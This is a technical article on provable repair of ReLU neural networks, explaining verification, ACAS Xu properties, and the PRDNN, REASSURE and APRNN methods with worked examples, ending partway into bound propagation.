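# Guaranteed and Tested Robustness of Repaired Neural Networks on Chosen Input Regions

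## What it means to guarantee a property on an input region

Provable repair corrects a neural network after training. Engineers choose a set of inputs, called the input region, and state a property, which is a requirement on the network's outputs in that region. They then change the network until they have a proof, called a guarantee, that it satisfies the property at every input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. The idea grew out of neural network verification, a field that proves or refutes such statements about networks without changing them.

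Most worked cases are small image classifiers and ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, mainly because larger networks are harder to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification remains a challenge beyond a few million neurons.

### Networks, regions and properties

A feedforward neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as one score per class. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The multipliers are called weights, the constants are called biases, and training adjusts both. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden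 layer computes N(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and deeper networks repeat the inner step.

A ReLU bends only at zero. As long as no unit switches between its zero state and its active state, the network computes one affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. So a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many linear pieces, with one affine function on each. Here is a toy network with one input and three hidden units:

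N(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.51) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.52)

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output has four linear pieces. It is 0 up to x = 0.50, rises to 1 at x = 0.51, falls back to 0 at x = 0.52 and stays there.

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.5. Properties of this kind have the form "for every x in P, N(x) lies in Q", where P is the input region and Q is the set of acceptable outputs. In the toy case, P is the interval from 0 to 1, and Q is every number up to 0.5. The network violates the property, even though it outputs 0 at all eleven of the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

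The region P can have several shapes. The simplest is a single point, where running the network once is enough to check the property. A line segment contains infinitely many points, so running the network on each one is impossible. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives the example of a digit classifier that is right on 96.5% of clean images and 20% of fogged ones. If I is a clean image and F is the same image in fog, the points (1 − t)·I + t·F, for t between 0 and 1, show the digit in every intermediate amount of fog. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input separately. A polytope is a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so boxes and line segments are polytopes. A norm ball contains every input within a distance ε of a given one. The ball is a box if distance means the largest change to any single pixel, and round if distance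 is Euclidean.

Norm balls are how researchers usually formalise "this image keeps its label under small changes". Take an image that a ten-class network reads as a 7. The label survives at x if the score for 7 is at least as high as every other score:

N(x)₇ − N(x)ⱼ ≥ 0 for every class j other than 7.

These are nine linear inequalities on the outputs that together define Q. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) expresses the subtraction as one extra affine layer at the end of the network, so the verifier only has to determine the signs of the outputs. This property is called local robustness, and it requires only that the predicted label stay the same across the input region. If the network misclassified the original image, proving the same inequalities for the wrong label would certify that it makes the same mistake throughout the region.

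The balls are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest between verification programs. The contest's problems on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, use ε between 1/255 and 8/255. This allows all 3,072 input numbers to change at once, each by a maximum of one to eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

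### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks and states ten properties that are still used to compare verifiers. Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruding aircraft, the angle θ to it, its heading ψ relative to the drone's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one score per possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values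 of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer. Written out, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

For every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

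The natural limits of the inputs supply the missing bounds, so P is a five-dimensional box. At these speeds the two aircraft would cover the gap in under a second. Q is not a polytope, because "not the lowest" is an "or" condition that holds when at least one of the four other scores is lower. The violation is simpler to write down, since it occurs when "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in about eight hours of computing.

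### Proof, search and counterexample

A single x in P whose output falls outside Q is a counterexample, and it is enough to disprove the property. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, verifiers look for a counterexample, and if they can show that none exists, they have proved the property.

A single counterexample disproves a property on a region, and anyone can check it by running the network once. In the toy case, x = 0.51 disproves the property for that network on the interval from 0 to 1 and on every interval containing it. A proof for a region, by contrast, also applies to every part of that region.

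A search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence, since it covers only the points it visited. Before Reluplex, certification work on the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient to prove the absence of faulty behaviour in a continuous network, and logically they were right, however many encounters were simulated. The inputs that break the toy property fill 1% of its region, so a hundred uniformly random draws will miss all of them with a probability of about 37%. More draws lower that probability but never to zero, and calculating it requires the 1% figure, which a tester does not know in advance. A regular grid can also miss violations that lie between its points.

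The competition's rules reflect this asymmetry. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input that the organisers can run. The organisers have no equally quick check for the answer "holds". Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs of such answers as a longer-term goal.

A proof that a property holds on P establishes nothing about inputs outside P. Adding the term 1000·ReLU(x − 1) to the toy network leaves its outputs for x between 0 and 1 unchanged, so any property that held there still holds, but at x = 1.01 the output jumps to 10. Similarly, a proof of property 3 covers an intruder at 1,800 feet but not one at 1,801 feet. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. Around one of them, they proved that the advisory stays the same when each input value moves by up to 0.025, but found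 a counterexample within 0.05. Proving robustness on a larger region can also take much longer. For another of the five inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and more than four hours at 0.1.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses "completeness" somewhat differently, to mean that any network the verifier rejects does violate the specification.

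Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because they have finitely many linear pieces, but it requires a lot of computation. A network with 300 ReLUs, each either zero or active, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or roughly 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although their own procedure avoided most of the case splitting in practice. Many verifiers are therefore incomplete. They compute a region that contains every possible output. If this region fits inside Q, the property is proved. Otherwise, the verifier may have to return "unknown".

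The ACAS Xu problem set in the 2026 competition has 186 pairs of a network and a property, with 116 seconds allowed for each. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three programs now settle all 186 pairs, proving the property for 139 and refuting it for 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that relies on incomplete bounds, proved 54 of the 139.

SobolBox, another entrant, is not sound. It samples the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns "holds" if the resulting range excludes a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu it gave 115 of them without a penalty, but on a set of image-generating networks the judges marked two of its answers as wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from an unsound method, which can work on many problems but gives answers that don't show when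 it has failed.

A program can have bugs even if its method is sound in theory. Eight of the thirteen entrants, including the winner, returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample.

### Repair, retraining and fine-tuning

Repair starts from a network N that violates a property and produces a network N′ with N′(x) in Q for every x in P. Halving the toy network's three output weights to 50, −100 and 50 repairs it. The output now rises to a single peak of 0.5 and then falls, so the property holds on the whole interval. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a repair point-wise if it concerns finitely many inputs and region-wise if at least one of its regions is infinite. Running the new network on every listed input is enough to confirm a point-wise repair, but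 a region-wise repair needs a proof because an infinite region has too many inputs to run.

A repair can meet the bare definition and still be useless. For example, a network that always outputs "strong left" satisfies property 3. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ask that a repair not only succeed on the specified inputs (efficacy) but also generalise to similar faulty inputs, leave dissimilar inputs alone, and be quick to compute. Drawdown is the accuracy a repair loses on inputs it was not meant to change.

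The usual remedies are retraining and fine-tuning. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, is 93.6% accurate on the standard ImageNet photographs but only 18% accurate on a collection of naturally difficult ones. It classified one fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Retraining on the old data plus the failures takes days or weeks, requires data that the owner may no longer have, and can introduce new faults. Fine-tuning on the failures alone takes fewer resources but has a greater risk of drawdown.

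Neither method gives any assurance about inputs outside the training list, because a network can have low error on the listed examples and still do almost anything on the inputs between them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* about retraining on inputs found by attacks, which typically improves robustness but doesn't guarantee it. An engineer can run a sound verifier on the retrained network afterwards. If verification succeeds, the guarantee is as good as any other, but it comes from the verifier, not the retraining. If it fails, the engineer has to try different training settings with no way to tell whether any of them would work. Provable repair methods make the proof part of the repair, either by solving for new weights under constraints that imply the property or by verifying after each change.

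### From adversarial examples to provable repair

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The paper describes adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that no model yet resisted such changes while keeping top accuracy on clean images.

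Reluplex followed in 2017 and handled networks with 300 hidden units, while earlier dedicated tools had coped with perhaps 10 to 20. One of its results also showed a need that repair methods later addressed. For property 8, Katz and colleagues found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and they announced retraining as the remedy.

Which work counts as the first provable repair depends on the definition. Dong and colleagues credit Goldberger and others with an earlier method that changes the output layer and guarantees the result for one concrete input. Their own method, from December 2020, covers regions. It splits P into parts, modifies the network separately for each part where verification fails, and adds a gate that sends each input to the right version. They report success on 98.46% of their ACAS Xu tasks and on about 95% to 97% of their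 image tasks. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced the term "provable repair problem" and algorithms that find the smallest sufficient change to a single layer, for finite sets of points and for polytopes. If the result must be one repaired network rather than several with a gate, region-wise repair probably dates from their work. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the same kind of guarantee to fairness, where the region is the set of all inputs similar to a given one.

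## Proofs that check finitely many points

A region-wise repair has to hold at infinitely many inputs. But a ReLU network has only finitely many linear pieces, and on each piece the outputs at the corners bound the outputs everywhere else. Checking a finite list of corners can therefore prove that the repair holds on the whole region. However, a repair changes the network's weights, which usually moves the corners.

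PRDNN, the tool that Sotoudeh and Thakur built for their 2021 method, keeps the corners where they are. REASSURE, from Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correcting network. APRNN, from Tao, Nawas and colleagues' *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), moves the pieces so that each region fits inside one of them.

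### One weight, two effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain their method on a network with one input x and three hidden units. The first unit is active only for negative inputs and doesn't matter here. The other two are h₂ = ReLU(x) and h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), so for x between 0 and 2 the network computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

This equals −x on [0, 1] and −1 on [1, 2].

Doubling the input weight of h₃ turns the unit into ReLU(2x − 1). Its slope doubles, so the values on its piece change. The unit also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the piece grows. At x = 0.75, where h₃ previously had no influence, the output goes from −0.75 to −0.25.

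This coupling makes repair hard. With x fixed at 0.75, the output as a function of the weight w is −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1), which stays flat until w reaches 4/3 and then rises. A solver searching for weights has to consider both the flat and rising cases, and the number of combinations can double with every unit and every input in the specification. Repairing even a single layer of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-hard.

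The general problem may be harder still. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k parameters can make the outputs acceptable on an entire polytope. If the new parameter values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class for questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?". If the parameters are continuous, it is in an analogous class for real numbers. Both results are upper bounds. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the problem is among the hardest in these classes.

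### Separate channels for activation and value

PRDNN avoids the coupling by running two copies of the network side by side. The activation channel works as usual but is used only to determine which units are active. The value channel computes the output. Each of its units passes its input through unchanged if the corresponding unit in the activation channel is active and outputs zero otherwise, rather than applying ReLU to its own input. As long as both channels have the same weights, the pair computes the same function as the original network.

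The repair changes only the value channel, where it doubles the weight of h₃. The output stays at −x on [0, 1] and becomes −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1 on [1, 2]. The boundary stays at x = 1, where the output now jumps from −1 to 0. An ordinary ReLU network cannot do this because it is always continuous.

Other activation functions need a more general rule. If the activation channel feeds the number a into a function σ, the value channel replaces σ by its tangent at a, which maps an input z to σ(a) + σ′(a)(z − a). For ReLU, the tangent is either z or 0, which gives the switching rule above. For a smooth function such as tanh, the tangent changes with the input, so the network has no linear pieces, but the method still works for individual points.

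### Repair as a linear program

With the activation channel frozen, the output depends linearly on the value weights of any one layer. The layers before it don't change, so the chosen layer receives fixed numbers and multiplies them by its weights. Every later step applies a fixed tangent or a fixed weighted sum. For a given input x, the repaired output is therefore exactly

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ,

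where Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights and J(x) is a matrix of known coefficients. If two layers changed at once, their changes would multiply each other and the formula would no longer be linear, so PRDNN repairs one layer at a time.

The requirement that N′(x) lie in a polytope Q then becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. If the size of Δ is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change, finding the smallest Δ that satisfies these inequalities is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Solvers can do this in polynomial time.

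In the example, let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the input weights of h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. The original outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 are −0.5 and −1. Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. The repaired outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The unit h₃ is inactive at 0.5, so its changes don't appear in the first line. The first requirement forces Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the second requirement becomes 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7, and the smallest change that satisfies this is Δ₃ = 1.133 with Δ₄ = 0.

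Both points now have acceptable outputs, −0.8 and −0.2. Between them, the repaired network computes −1.6x up to x = 1 and about 0.533x − 1 after that. Its output is close to −1.6 just left of x = 1 and about −0.47 just right of it. The original network gave −1 on both sides. The repair still meets its specification, which covers only the two points.

### Why the corners are enough

Now let the specification cover a whole polytope P. The linear pieces divide P into smaller polytopes. Take one of these, R, with corners v₁, …, vₖ. Every point x in R is a weighted average of the corners:

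x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where no λᵢ is negative and they add up to 1.

On R the repaired network is affine, so N′(x) = Mx + c for some fixed M and c. Since the λᵢ add up to 1, this gives

N′(x) = λ₁(Mv₁ + c) + … + λₖ(Mvₖ + c).

The output at x is thus the same weighted average of the outputs at the corners. Let a·y ≤ b be one of the inequalities that define Q. If every corner output satisfies it, then a·N′(x) is a weighted average of numbers that are at most b, so a·N′(x) ≤ b. The same holds for every other inequality of Q and for every piece, so N′(x) lies in Q for every x in P. Conversely, if the outputs throughout the interior of R lie in Q, so do their limits at the corners, so the corner conditions are also necessary.

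The proof requires R to be a linear piece of the repaired network. PRDNN starts with only the original network's pieces, but these stay the same because it changes only value weights. It can therefore list all the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, before solving for the weights.

A corner on the boundary between two pieces needs an entry for each piece, since the repaired output may jump there. Each entry uses its piece's affine function, extended to the boundary.

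For the one-input network, Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for an output between −0.8 and −0.4 on the whole interval [0.5, 1.5]. The original network violates this everywhere to the right of 0.8. The interval overlaps two pieces, [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5], which makes four key points:

| Key point | Repaired output, to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1, from the left | −1 − Δ₂ |
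| 1, from the right | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

The first row allows Δ₂ from −0.2 to 0.6 and the second from −0.6 to −0.2, so only −0.2 satisfies both. With Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0, the four outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, so a single weight change of −0.2 repairs the whole interval. The repaired network computes −0.8x up to x = 1 and 0.2x − 1 after that, with no jump there.

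The third row differs from the published version, which repeats −1 − Δ₂ and omits Δ₃ + Δ₄. The paper's appendix on boundary points implies that these changes to h₃ belong in the formula, because h₃ is active on the right-hand piece. The answer of −0.2 is still correct because it doesn't change h₃. But the published constraints would also allow Δ₂ = −0.2, Δ₃ = 1 and Δ₄ = −1.5, which gives an acceptable output of −0.7 at x = 1.5 but an unacceptable −1.3 just to the right of x = 1.

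Constraining only the two ends of the interval would not have been enough. A total change of about 0.133 brings both ends into range but leaves the output just left of x = 1 between −1 and −0.87, outside the allowed range.

### What "infeasible" proves

If the linear program has no solution, the solver can prove that no change to that layer's value weights satisfies the specification while everything else stays fixed. Fine-tuning never produces such a proof. When Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair SqueezeNet on 752 difficult photographs at once, they succeeded on seven of its ten repairable layers, proved the task impossible on two, and ran out of time on one.

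The proof doesn't cover repairs that change other layers, several layers together, or the activation channel. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, that lie on the same affine piece. The specification requires an output of at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. On an affine piece, the output at 3 is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed 0.45 if they meet their requirements. PRDNN fails on every layer, but an ordinary network with a bend between these inputs can satisfy all three requirements, and APRNN finds one.

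When no activation function follows the last layer, changing that layer's weights cannot move any piece, so the separate channels make no difference. An "infeasible" result then also means that no change to the last layer of the ordinary network can achieve the repair, and a successful repair can be copied directly into that network without a second channel.

### REASSURE: a patch confined to one piece

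PRDNN finds the smallest change to the weights, but this change may still alter outputs far from the repaired region. In the interval repair above, the change of −0.2 also moves the output at x = 2 from −1 to −0.6, even though the specification only covers inputs up to 1.5. Fu and Li argue that a repair should instead limit the change in the outputs and preserve the outputs for inputs away from the fault.

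REASSURE starts from a faulty input and computes the linear piece A that contains it. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which holds when the unit is in the same state as at the faulty input. The tool then looks for an affine patch p such that f(x) + p(x) lies in Q for every x in A, where f is the original network. Among all such patches, it picks the one whose largest absolute value on A is smallest.

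Such a patch always exists because, in the worst case, p can cancel f on the piece and replace it with a constant acceptable output.

Fu and Li illustrate this with the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, where the output must lie between 0 and 2. The only faulty piece is the one with both units active. There f equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, and its values at the four corners are:

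| Corner of the faulty piece | Original output | With the published patch | With a rescaling patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The published patch, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, brings the highest output down to 2 but pushes another corner below 0, so it isn't a valid repair. The error is only in the example, since the method's linear program would have rejected this patch. A rescaling recipe in the paper's appendix gives a valid patch, p(x) = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3, which multiplies the output on the piece by 2/3. Its largest change is 1, at the corner (1, 1). No valid patch can have a smaller largest change, because the output there has to fall from 3 to at most 2.

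The patch must not apply everywhere, so REASSURE builds a second small network, the support network, that outputs 1 on A and drops to 0 outside. Write the piece as m inequalities aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, and let zᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢx be the slack in each. The expression

s(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)

equals 1 when the slack is zero or positive, 0 when it is −1/γ or lower, and rises in a straight line in between. The support network computes g = ReLU(s(z₁) + … + s(zₘ) − m + 1). This is 1 if all the inequalities hold, and 0 as soon as the input breaks one of them by 1/γ or more. The number γ sets how steep the drop is.

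The last step combines the two networks. With K an upper limit on |p| over the whole input domain, the repaired network is f + h, where

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K).

On the piece, g = 1 and h equals p. Where g = 0, both terms are ReLUs of numbers that are zero or negative, so h = 0 and the output doesn't change. In the narrow band between these two regions, h changes gradually from p to 0, which keeps the repaired network continuous.

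The proof holds for any positive γ on the piece itself, but Fu and Li's proof that correct pieces elsewhere stay correct requires a large enough γ. They show that a sufficient value exists but not how to compute it, and they list finding a lower bound as future work. Their proof therefore does not certify that γ = 10, the value used in the example, is large enough.

Neighbouring faulty pieces share a boundary, where two active patches would correct the same output twice. REASSURE therefore applies the first patch p₁ to all the faulty pieces, then adds p₂ − p₁ on every piece except the first, then p₃ − p₂ on every piece except the first two, and so on, so that the terms on each piece add up to that piece's own patch. The proof for this construction again requires a large enough γ, this time even inside the repaired region, because a later patch can extend into a piece that an earlier one has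 repaired.

Tao and colleagues dispute that REASSURE is sound, because it returns an incorrect network instead of reporting a failure when two points on the same piece have conflicting requirements. They also describe failures when one piece belongs to two regions with different specifications, and on the boundary between neighbouring pieces with different specifications. Fu and Li define area repair with a single output set Q for the whole region, so their theorem doesn't seem to cover these cases. These cases still matter in practice, because repairing several misclassified images usually requires a different label for each.

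### APRNN: one piece per region

The two earlier tools add either a second channel or a patch to the network. APRNN changes only the ordinary weights and biases, which moves the network's linear pieces. It therefore requires each region of the specification to lie entirely inside one linear piece of the repaired network, so that only the region's corners need checking.

Another one-input network shows why this requirement is necessary. For positive x, it computes 0.5x − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5, which bends at x = 2. The output should lie between 0 and 0.4 on the interval [1.5, 3]. Tao and colleagues first repair only the two endpoints, which brings the outputs there to 0.35 and 0.4. The output still peaks at about 0.532 at x = 2 because the bend remains inside the interval.

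For each region, APRNN picks a reference point, runs it through the original network and records which units are active. It then requires every corner of the region to produce the same activation pattern in the repaired network. This adds one inequality per corner and unit, which constrains the unit's input to be positive if the unit was active at the reference point and negative if it was not.

If a unit's input is positive at all the corners, it is positive throughout the region, because the earlier layers are affine there and an affine function never falls below its lowest corner value. Applying this to each layer in order shows that no unit switches in the region. The whole network is therefore affine there, and the argument about weighted averages completes the proof.

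These inequalities must be linear in the unknown parameters. To avoid products of unknowns, each step changes the weights of only one layer, together with the biases of that layer and later ones. Changing the biases of several layers keeps the inequalities linear because the network adds biases and never multiplies them by one another. APRNN can change the weights of several layers by taking several steps. The early steps only bring each region inside a single piece, and the last step also imposes the output requirement.

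In the example, the first step moves the bend from x = 2 to x = 3, the end of the interval. The second step adjusts the output layer, after which the output rises in a straight line from 0.1 at x = 1.5 to 0.4 at x = 3.

An APRNN failure proves less than an "infeasible" result from PRDNN. It shows only that no solution exists for the chosen layers, steps and reference points, with one affine function per region, so other choices may still succeed. In the three-input example above, APRNN also fails if the reference points keep all three inputs on one piece, but it succeeds with the reference points 1.5, 3 and 3.5.

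### What each method requires

| | PRDNN | REASSURE | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | Piecewise linear for regions, almost any for single points | ReLU and others that are continuous and piecewise linear | Any with some linear pieces |
| Acceptable outputs | A convex polytope for each region | One convex polytope for all faulty pieces | A convex polytope for each region |
| What changes | Value weights of one layer | Nothing in the original network, but a patch is added | Weights and biases, in one or more layers |
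| Regions | Any polytope in theory, one or two dimensions in practice | Whole linear pieces | Any polytope given by its corners |
| What someone must list | All corners of all pieces in the region | All faulty pieces | All corners of the region |
| Repaired network | May jump between pieces | Continuous, larger | Continuous, same size |

APRNN's condition on activation functions allows Hardswish, which is 0 up to −3, equals its input from 3 up, and curves in between. APRNN forces every unit out of the curved part. Tao and colleagues also report repairing single points in networks with GELU, a smooth function that is not exactly linear anywhere, so their theorems don't strictly apply to it.

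The condition on the output set excludes most "or" conditions, such as the one in property 3. Property 8 of the ACAS Xu networks is another "or" condition, since it accepts either of two advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur made it stricter by choosing in advance which of the two the repaired network should give, based on which one the faulty network ranked higher.

They describe making this choice separately at each key point, but the proof works only if all the corners of a piece share the same choice. Suppose the advisory with the lowest score wins, and only the first two of three advisories are acceptable. An acceptable advisory wins at a corner with scores (0, 10, 1) and at another with scores (10, 0, 1), but halfway between them the scores are (5, 5, 1) and the third advisory wins. Making one choice per piece avoids this problem.

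PRDNN returned "infeasible" for every layer of this network except the last. Because it used the stricter property, these results rule out only repairs that satisfy that property, and repairing one of those layers might still achieve property 8 itself.

### The cost of the lists

All of these proofs depend on finite lists, which can be very long. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially in the worst case, but Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that a network with m hidden units typically has about mⁿ pieces on an n-dimensional region. Ignoring constant factors, an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden units, would have about 300 pieces along a line, 90,000 on a plane and 2.4 trillion in the full five-dimensional input space.

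Even computing the length of the list is hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the pieces is NP-hard and #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that approximating the number is also hard for networks with two or more.

Lines take little computation by comparison. For 100 lines between clean and fogged digits, PRDNN needed 16,024 key points. Each piece of a line has two ends, so the average line had about 80 pieces. With ten classes, each key point contributes nine inequalities, so the linear program had about 144,000. Finding the pieces took one second, but solving the program took more than ten minutes when the repair was in the middle layer.

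For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space, which produced over 150,000 key points. The slices have no volume in that space, so the guarantee leaves out almost all of the region that property 8 describes.

The proof works in any dimension, but the program that computes the pieces is limited to two. Fu and Li used another program to find 87 faulty pieces of a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and ran PRDNN on them. Listing the corners took 25 seconds, and solving the linear program took less than one second.

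REASSURE can use linear programming duality instead of listing corners. The condition "p(x) ≤ H for every x in A" means that the maximum of p over the piece A is at most H. By duality, this maximum equals the minimum of another linear program, whose variables are multipliers for the inequalities that define A. Any valid multipliers that give a value of H or less prove the condition, so the tool can add the multipliers as extra unknowns.

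It enlarges the network for each piece instead. Tao and colleagues calculate that one patch adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. In a deeper classifier, patches for 500 pieces raised the total from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million.

Fu and Li can reduce this overhead by deleting redundant inequalities. In their collision-avoidance network, an average of 3.28 of the 125 inequalities per piece remained, and each patch needed only 66 new parameters. They can also attach the patch at a later layer with fewer inputs, but the change is then local in terms of that layer's values rather than the original inputs.

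APRNN can repair five-dimensional regions because it does not need the original network's linear pieces. Tao and colleagues divided the input regions of all five safety properties that apply to one ACAS Xu network into 27,600 simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, each with only six corners. The repaired network satisfies the properties throughout these regions.

The amount of computation depends more on the number of corners than on the number of input dimensions. Tao and colleagues also repaired regions spanned by seven rotated copies of a foggy "8". These images have 784 pixels, but each region has just seven corners.

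Boxes are much worse, because a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. When Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of a digit vary by up to 0.1 each and held the others fixed, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds (about 3.7 hours). If all 784 pixels may vary, as in the usual definition of local robustness, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many for any computer to list. The same box can be described by two inequalities per pixel, 1,568 in total, so proofs on such regions have to start from the inequalities, as bound propagation does.

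## Proofs that bound the output over the whole region

Bound propagation uses the limits on the inputs to compute limits on the values in the first layer, uses those to compute limits on the second layer, and so on up to the output. If the final limits fit inside the acceptable set Q, every output on the region lies in Q, which proves the property without listing the corners of the region.

The computed limits are usually wider than the true range of outputs, so a verifier or repair tool that relies on them must make them tight enough to prove the desired property.

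### Interval bounds

The simplest version keeps one interval for each input and each unit's output. Suppose a unit computes v = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Setting xᵢ to uᵢ where wᵢ is positive and to lᵢ where wᵢ is negative gives the upper limit on v, and the opposite choices give the lower limit. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Computing these intervals for the whole network takes about as long as running it twice.

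Take the one-input network from the previous section, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), on the interval [0.5, 1.5]. The output falls from −0.5 to −1 as x rises to 1 and then stays at −1, so its exact range is [−1, −0.5]. Interval arithmetic proceeds as follows:

- ReLU(x) lies in [0.5, 1.5].
- x − 1 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 0.5].
- y therefore lies in [−1.5 + 0, −0.5 + 0.5], which is [−1.5, 0].

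This is correct but three times as wide as the exact range. An output of −1.5 would require x to be 1.5 in the first term and at most 1 in the second. The calculation allows this because it keeps only the range of each term, not the fact that both depend on the same x.

Now suppose the property is y ≥ −1.2. The network satisfies it, but a lower limit of −1.5 doesn't prove that. The limit doesn't refute the property either, since no input produces −1.5. The correct result at this point is "unknown", and treating that as "unsafe" would wrongly reject the network.

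### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation recovers some of the lost information by keeping x in the formulas. If a unit's input z stays positive on the whole region, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if z stays negative, ReLU(z) is 0. Only a unit whose input can have either sign, which researchers call unstable, needs an approximation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, give the usual one. For z between l and u, with l < 0 < u,

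kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any k from 0 to 1.

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower bound holds because kz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

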